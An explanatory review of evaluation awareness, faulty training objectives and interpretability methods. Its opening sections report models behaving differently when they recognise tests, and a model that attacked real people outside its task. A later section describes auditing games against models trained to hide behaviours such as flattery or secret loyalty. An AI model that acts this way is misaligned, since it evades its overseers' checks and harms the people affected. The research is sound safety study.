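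Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.15% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations, which is about 32 times as often.

In the 2026 study, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, and relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These figures measure what the model can recognise when asked. During traditional alignment tests, its written reasoning included a statement that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. In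 the simulated deployments, all measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

Newer models more often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting on it.

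Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, comes closer to measuring how test awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and scored how strongly those signs were connected to a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate a connection in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the change.

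OpenAI has also written that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This makes improvements between versions hard to interpret. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing the test, and only better training would make them safer in use.

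The follow-up tests came after an incident in which Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network but had left it connected to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

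Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model believed that nobody real was involved. A model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could do the same harm in ordinary use.

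## Training objectives written by hand and the argument for explanation

The thumbs ratings that helped train GPT-4o were a proxy for whether a reply was good for the person who read it, which nobody had recorded. Most training objectives are similar proxies. A developer has to write down a quantity for training to minimise or maximise, and can only include things that someone has thought of and measured. A model can then score very well on that quantity, both on held-out data and in use, while the decision outcome is poor. Some researchers argue that people could catch such faults if they could see what a model's output depends on.

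### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial models to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these models at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if the model scored them above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

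The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but insurance records do not include a measure of need. The developer therefore trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Judged by cost, the model treated Black and White patients similarly. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

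The reason is that Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty limits access to care, and that discrimination and mistrust further reduce the care Black patients receive. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate these patients' needs, even though race was not among its inputs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

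They also trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
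| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on costs is best at predicting costs, and the one trained on conditions is best at predicting conditions. A held-out score can't show which label to use, because it is measured against whichever label was chosen. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients the model had scored similarly.

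The model predicted costs correctly before and after its launch, so the problem did not depend on distribution shift, and a larger test set would only have confirmed the model's accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, and traced it to the label. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, at a given score, by 84%. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now asks developers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, which they can answer before training a model.

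### Rewards for self-driving cars

A cost label comes from existing records, but in reinforcement learning the designer often has to invent the objective by writing a reward function that assigns a number to every step. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, explain why it is hard to write a training objective for driving by hand. A good drive makes progress, avoids collisions, obeys the law, saves fuel, keeps passengers comfortable and avoids causing trouble for other road users. The designer must think of each of these goals, find a way to measure it and decide how much weight to give it. Anything the designer forgets has no effect on the reward, so a car trained without a term for passenger comfort may brake and accelerate harshly.

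Even progress is hard to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving, ten of which it examines in detail. Two of the checks are for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. The table gives the main results of the other six.

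| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of measuring results? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept only a reasonable risk of crashing? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of speed |
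| Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy behaved well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper fully describe the task and the reward? | Yes in 1 of 10 |

Rewarding a particular driving behaviour is risky because the same behaviour can be wrong in another situation. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

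A small example shows how a reward can favour a crash. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a collision costs 40. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car gets none. Raising the penalty above 50 corrects the order, but the reward may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculate the share of successful trips, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

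G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a drive. With a penalty of 150, a crash halfway is worth −100, so p is 1/2. If trips are 10 km long, the reward then approves of a car that crashes every 15 km. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of 10 million points, or 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

Designers have a reason to avoid such penalties, because a policy crashes constantly when it starts learning and may learn never to move if the penalty is huge. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start training with a competent policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also point out that adjusting a reward until the car behaves well may fit the reward to one training method and one set of test roads, much as a developer can overfit to a test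 set by using it repeatedly.

Most of these checks compare the objective itself with human judgement, so they do not need a trained policy. But someone has to choose the comparisons. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic methods.

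### Pneumonia patients with asthma

People who can't list every fault in advance might still recognise one in a model they can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

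Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

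The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving out the asthma column or retraining without those patients. But they decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

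### Two questions about the same patients

The model estimated

P(death | features, the care such patients used to get)

while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs

P(death | features, sent home)

Patients' risk under past care can be far below their risk at home when that care was effective. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, but 25% would die at home. The held-out asthma patients also received intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% has an average squared error of 0.0475 on them, while a model that predicts 25% has an error of 0.0875. The model that would send the patients home therefore scores better on the held-out test, even though 250 in 1,000 would die at home instead of 50 in intensive care. Results from live use would eventually reveal the problem, but only through the extra deaths.

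The prediction of 5% is suitable for some purposes. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of lecture slides by Caruana, describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to customers who get the usual care, which is what the records describe.

### An additive model that people can read and edit

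Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a kind of model that is both readable and accurate. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where p is the predicted chance of death and b sets the average risk. Each f_j is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into a number of points. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Here the curves can take any shape, and the model has 46 of them and ten pairs. A doctor can look at all 56 as graphs.

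The model adds up the points. An average risk of 10% corresponds to b = −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points and a very high fever adds 1. If everything else about a patient contributes nothing, the total is −0.85, which is a risk of 30%. If a history of asthma contributes −0.3, the risk falls to 24%, and anyone looking at the asthma graph can see why. Setting that graph to zero restores the 30%, and an expert could instead redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

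On 4,352 held-out patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. The original project's gap between 0.86 and 0.77 came from a different dataset. On this one, the neural network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, so the readable additive model lost little or no accuracy.

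The graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data had no recorded values in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

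### The premises of the argument

Lipton's 2016 essay traces the demand for interpretable models to a mismatch between performance on a test set and the real consequences of deployment. Common scores are computed only from predictions and true labels, so people who also want an interpretation must care about something those scores don't measure.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanation comes from an incomplete statement of the problem. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which one can quantify, as with the margin of error around a held-out score. One of their examples is a system that chooses treatments to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will follow them. Explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think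 every system needs explanations. Sorting letters by postal code, for instance, works well enough without them.

Neither paper sets out its argument step by step, but as a way of catching faults in an objective, it seems to need five premises:

1. The held-out score cannot register the fault.
2. The fault lies in what the model relies on.
3. The explanation reports this faithfully.
4. A person who reads the explanation recognises the fault.
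5. Someone can then repair the model.

The pneumonia case strengthens the claim about the score, because using the asthma pattern raised the model's score on the held-out test. But this holds only for a given label. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the cost model's fault with ordinary statistics once they had a better measure of health, and Lipton also expects richer performance measures to close part of the gap. No such measure was available for asthma patients, because the records could not show how those who went to intensive care would have fared at home.

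The asthma graph clearly shows a model relying on the wrong thing for its purpose. The problem with the cost model is harder to see. An explanation might have listed earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, which are all sensible grounds for predicting a patient's needs. The fault was in the label, and a reader who didn't know the label could easily have approved the list. Omissions are also hard to see. An explanation of the cholesterol system would describe how it uses the patient's data, and the reader would have to notice that it doesn't account for whether the patient will take the pills.

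**Faithfulness.** An additive model's graphs describe it exactly, because they are the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the usual explanation of a neural network as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the network's behaviour. Lipton gives examples of how explanations can mislead. A map of the pixels that matter most to an image classifier may change greatly when a single pixel changes. A program trained to imitate people's explanations may produce plausible ones that don't describe how the system chose its action.

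In the 1990s, nobody had explained how the neural networks made their predictions. The asthma rule came from a different model trained on similar data, and the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the same pattern. This inference was reasonable, but because it was based on the data, it couldn't show how strongly the networks relied on asthma or what else they had learned.

The graph shows that a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk, but not that intensive care is the reason or what would happen without it. The researchers needed medical knowledge to recognise the danger, which someone else might have mistaken for a discovery. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that to justify an expert system's recommendation, the system or the expert using it must show how the recommendation rests on causal relationships in medicine.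 A simple model doesn't supply these relationships. Lipton (2017) writes in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones.

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors believed. Suppose patients with diabetes also got somewhat better care than others, so that diabetes adds 0.1 points in the model but would add 0.6 for patients at home. The graph would still show diabetes raising risk, as doctors expect, so probably nobody would question it. A surprising graph isn't always wrong. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected retirement and changes in insurance, other variables or chance. Experiments with users are needed to measure how often people notice faults in explanations.

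Editing the asthma graph is simple, but the records don't show what the new value should be. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, and any positive value is an expert's estimate. Either edit will probably worsen the held-out score, so the score can't confirm that the edit worked. Caruana and colleagues did not test an edited model on patients.

Deleting the asthma column before training may not fix the problem, because other features can carry the same information. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have asthma, and that 5% of them die, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 10% of the others, and that wheezing itself does not affect the risk of death. Overall, 8.2% of wheezing patients die, compared with 10.9% of the rest, so a model trained without the asthma column predicts a lower risk for patients who wheeze. Most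 patients with asthma still get too low a score, and the pattern is now harder to recognise.

For this reason, Caruana advises developers to leave suspect features in during training and edit the model afterwards. In the example, a model that has both columns can attribute the whole difference to asthma, and a developer can then remove that effect. Real data are rarely this simple, and a model may divide one pattern among several related features. The graphs also depend on which features the model includes. According to Lipton, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

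### Objections to relying on explanations

In a 2020 paper quoted in the online essay *EIS II*, Krishnan objects to treating explanation as a goal. In many cases where people complain about a black box, "interpretability is a means to a further end", such as fairness or reliability. Insisting on an interpretation then presents one possible solution as the problem. According to a summary of the paper in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan also considers terms such as "interpretable" too vague to serve as requirements. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand doesn't specify what they should understand or what it means to understand an algorithm.

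The cost model supports Krishnan's argument, since Obermeyer and colleagues found and largely fixed the model's fault without interpreting how it weighed its inputs. The pneumonia researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they wanted to find faults that nobody had thought of. One can't write a specific test for such faults, but reading a whole model is one way to look for them. One can therefore accept Krishnan's view that explanation is only a means and still hold that it is a good means to some ends.

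Choosing logistic regression over the neural networks could also harm some patients, because it is less accurate. With an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86, it correctly ranks nine fewer of every 100 pairs of a patient who died and a patient who survived. However, the AUC was measured on deaths under past care, so part of the networks' advantage may have come from patterns like the asthma one, which would have been dangerous in use. In a review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

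Another objection is that examining the data would work just as well. *EIS II* illustrates this with an invented story based on a real incident in 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the story, one researcher analyses the network in detail and proposes a change to it, which makes the software label gorillas as people. Another looks at the training images, sees that few of them show Black people, and mostly solves the problem by adding more. According to a reader's comment under the essay, Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

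The objection has some force in the pneumonia case. A plain table of death rates would have shown that patients with asthma died less often, and 46 such tables take no longer to read than 46 graphs. But a table can't separate the effect of asthma from the effects of other factors that accompany it. If patients with asthma were younger on average, a doctor might attribute their low death rate to age and not investigate further. The additive model estimates the contributions of asthma and age separately, and shows which patterns will affect its predictions. With either the table or the model, the reader must already know that asthma is dangerous.

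Both methods become harder as the data grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The model had 4,456 terms, and for each of three patients the researchers discussed only the six that added most to the predicted risk. They recommend sorting terms by importance when there are too many to read. A pattern that endangers a small group of patients could be far down that list.

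## Experiments on whether explanations reveal faults

Researchers who build a fault into a model know what a faithful explanation should report, and they can count how many readers notice the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. LIME hides parts of the input in many random combinations, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with the largest weights make up the explanation.

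### Wolves in snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

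At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large effect on whether people recognised the fault, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also easy to see and name, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

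To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on text classifiers that were simple enough to read directly and used at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Its explanations of photographs may be less dependable. *LIMEtree* (2020) found that they depend on the colour used to cover hidden parts of the image. A patch of snow filled with its own average colour still looks like snow, so covering it this way may barely change the prediction. *LIMEtree* therefore questions whether snow mattered in the husky photograph. But the paper tested a network that names dog breeds, not the deliberately faulty classifier, whose behaviour on the 60 extra photographs had already shown that it used snow.

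In another of the 2016 experiments, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. The posts contained clues that don't carry over to other texts, such as header information and authors' names. A version trained after many of these clues were removed scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two for a handful of posts usually chose the better one.

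Other workers then read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. Workers who knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen the web pages needed about 11 minutes to produce each improved classifier. They could do this because it takes no expertise to recognize that, for example, an author's name is a poor sign of atheism.

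### Source tags and a pinball table

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found faults that nobody had planted. They used a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the input pixels, giving each pixel a score for its share. A heat map of the scores shows which parts of the picture contributed most to the output.

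Researchers compared two image classifiers that both had excellent test scores. For pictures of horses, one classifier's heat map covered the horse and rider. The other's often covered the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Nobody had noticed these tags in the collection of 9,963 images, and the held-out pictures had them too. When the researchers cut out the tag, the second classifier became much less sure that it was looking at a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Edits like these are better evidence that a heat map shows what the classifier relies on than how plausible the map looks.

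The first classifier also had a fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. They found it only when a program grouped maps with similar patterns.

Of their examples, the one from a pinball video game comes closest to a case of a badly written training objective. A network trained to maximise its score did better than people, but its heat maps gradually stopped covering the flippers. The researchers watched those games and saw the network nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real table, a few strong nudges would end the turn. Anyone watching the games could have seen the nudging without a heat map, though the maps gave the researchers a reason to look.

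### Cues that the reader does not suspect

In these cases the researchers were reading the output of their own method, and they did not measure how often a reader would miss a fault or suspect one that wasn't there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined both kinds of error. They added artefacts to images so that they could verify which models relied on them, then tested three types of explanation:

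- feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, as LIME and heat maps do;
- concept activation, which measures how far a model's internal activity reflects a concept such as stripes;
- training point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

All three were ineffective when the user didn't already know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can show that the background matters but not that the blur is the reason, and someone has to think of blur before measuring it as a concept.

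Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't. These false alarms matter because most models a developer checks may not have the fault. Suppose 5 of 100 models have it, and explanations lead the developer to suspect 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. The developer then investigates about 32 models, of which only 4 are faulty.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. It compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious cue with explanations of models that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the fault. But a developer with only one model can't make this comparison and might see nothing odd in its explanations.

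### What an attribution cannot establish

Some limits on feature attribution are mathematical, so careful reading can't overcome them. Many attribution methods are complete, meaning that the features' scores add up to the difference between the prediction for a case and the average prediction. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and applicants are split equally among the three incomes below.

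| Income | Default risk in model A | Default risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 2% | 12% |
| Average | 8% | 8% |

An applicant who earns 40,000 has a predicted risk of 10% in both models, two points above the average. Income is the only feature, so any complete attribution method must give it a score of +2 points in both. Raising the applicant's income to 60,000 would cut the predicted risk to 2% in model A but increase it to 12% in model B. A rule based only on the attribution must give the same answer for both models about whether earning more would help, so it is right for only one of them, which is no better than guessing.

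With several features, completeness alone doesn't determine each score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that are both complete and linear, meaning that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. For any score and any way the prediction could respond to small changes in a feature, there is a model that has both. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's predictions for cases very different from the applicant's, which can be changed without changing its predictions near the applicant.

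This shows only that such behavior is possible in a flexible class of models, not how often it occurs in trained ones. The bank can also answer the applicant's question without an attribution, by entering a higher income and looking at the new prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they moved the source tag.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be simultaneously faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). The main proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a computer-checked version.

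Suppose income and savings rise and fall together. Two models can then be equally accurate, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking has the same order for both, because they are equally good models of the same data. A ranking can't be both faithful and stable unless it leaves income and savings tied, in which case it is not complete. A bank that retrains its model could therefore find that the main reason for refusals has switched from income to savings, with no change in accuracy.

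### Clinicians who saw the fault highlighted

Faithful explanations are useful only if people act on them correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models made identical predictions but differed in how many input features they used and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who saw a model with few features whose workings were visible were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them.

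Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested biased models in a medical trial. They gave clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The Hospitalist reports that clinicians were randomly assigned, 226 to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

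The explanations made the fault visible by marking what the model was using in the patient's images. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy from that level by more than 11 percentage points, or by about 9 when they came with explanations. Each group saw nearly 700 biased predictions, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, explanations prevented only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy. With the standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than 4 points.

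Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for a clinician to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted bone shows that the model relied on it, but the clinician still has to conclude that the prediction deserves less weight. The graduate students in the husky experiment knew about spurious cues, and Ribeiro and colleagues asked them directly how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Written cases also lack the time pressure and extra information of a real ward, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

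Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another study, with 118 participants, explanations that showed how an image would have to change to get a different prediction did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Greater trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable, and in the husky experiment the useful result was a fall in trust.

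### Searching for behaviour hidden in a language model

For language models, researchers often measure the value of an explanation with an "auditing game". They train a model to have a hidden fault, then compare how often investigators find it with and without a particular tool. Marks and co-authors (2025) used this design for a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expands it to 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to admit it.

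The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a language model. It questioned the model being tested and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run was successful if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful runs |
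|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The investigator writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

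Without the helper, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat. They produce more varied behaviour for the investigator to look at, but don't explain how the model works.

The tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped with only some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but the rate stayed at about 34% among those that had learned from conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made the results worse.

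Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence of the hidden behaviour without helping the investigator find it. In different cases, the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The clinicians had similar trouble with highlighted bones, so using a machine to read the evidence doesn't remove the problem of recognising what it shows.

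### Predicting the effect of an edit

Hidden behaviours that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software collects 30 replies to each of many prompts, flags unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

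In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

These experiments test faithfulness, because a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict which edits will change it. Karvonen and colleagues gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would make a large difference. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions.

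None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study, for predictors from three companies, and after a language model spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the claims about edits that did matter came with a description of a causal link between them.

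This doesn't show that the tools' descriptions were false. They sometimes supplied a useful fact, but about as often they left out what mattered or misled the predictor. The test also excluded any tool that changes the model's input or internal activity, because such a tool could run the experiment itself. The exclusion makes the comparison fair, but a developer has no reason to follow that rule. Investigating by editing prompts costs about one or two dollars and gives a direct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still treats as an open problem how tools that read a model's internals could give investigators who edit prompts a clear advantage.

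### Describing what preference data reward

If the fault is in the training objective, one can try to explain the objective as well as the trained model. Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which people see two replies to a prompt and choose one, so the objective is implicit in thousands of choices that nobody has summarised. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for describing in words what these choices reward.

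The method has three steps. A small network learns 32 recurring differences between paired replies, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model then looks at examples of each difference and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each difference changes a reply's chance of being preferred to another of the same length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference in that dataset. Users often voted for the toxic alternative. In HH-RLHF, another common dataset, replies that complied with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. Many developers mix the two datasets and may be rewarding opposite behaviour without knowing it.

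Movva and colleagues then relabelled the LMArena examples that penalised refusals of harmful requests and trained on the corrected data. The safety score on a standard benchmark rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. A benchmark score is a held-out score, so this result doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the corrected data would treat its users.

The descriptions also agree fairly well with what people say about their choices. For 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the person's written reason matched at least one of the differences the method identified, compared with 33.3% for differences chosen at random from those that didn't apply. Three outside researchers found all 47 descriptions they checked understandable and 41 of them helpful. But the descriptions miss some of what predicts people's choices. Their average AUC is 0.672, while a model trained for prediction alone reaches 0.766.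 The descriptions are also based on correlations, which might reflect something else about the replies.

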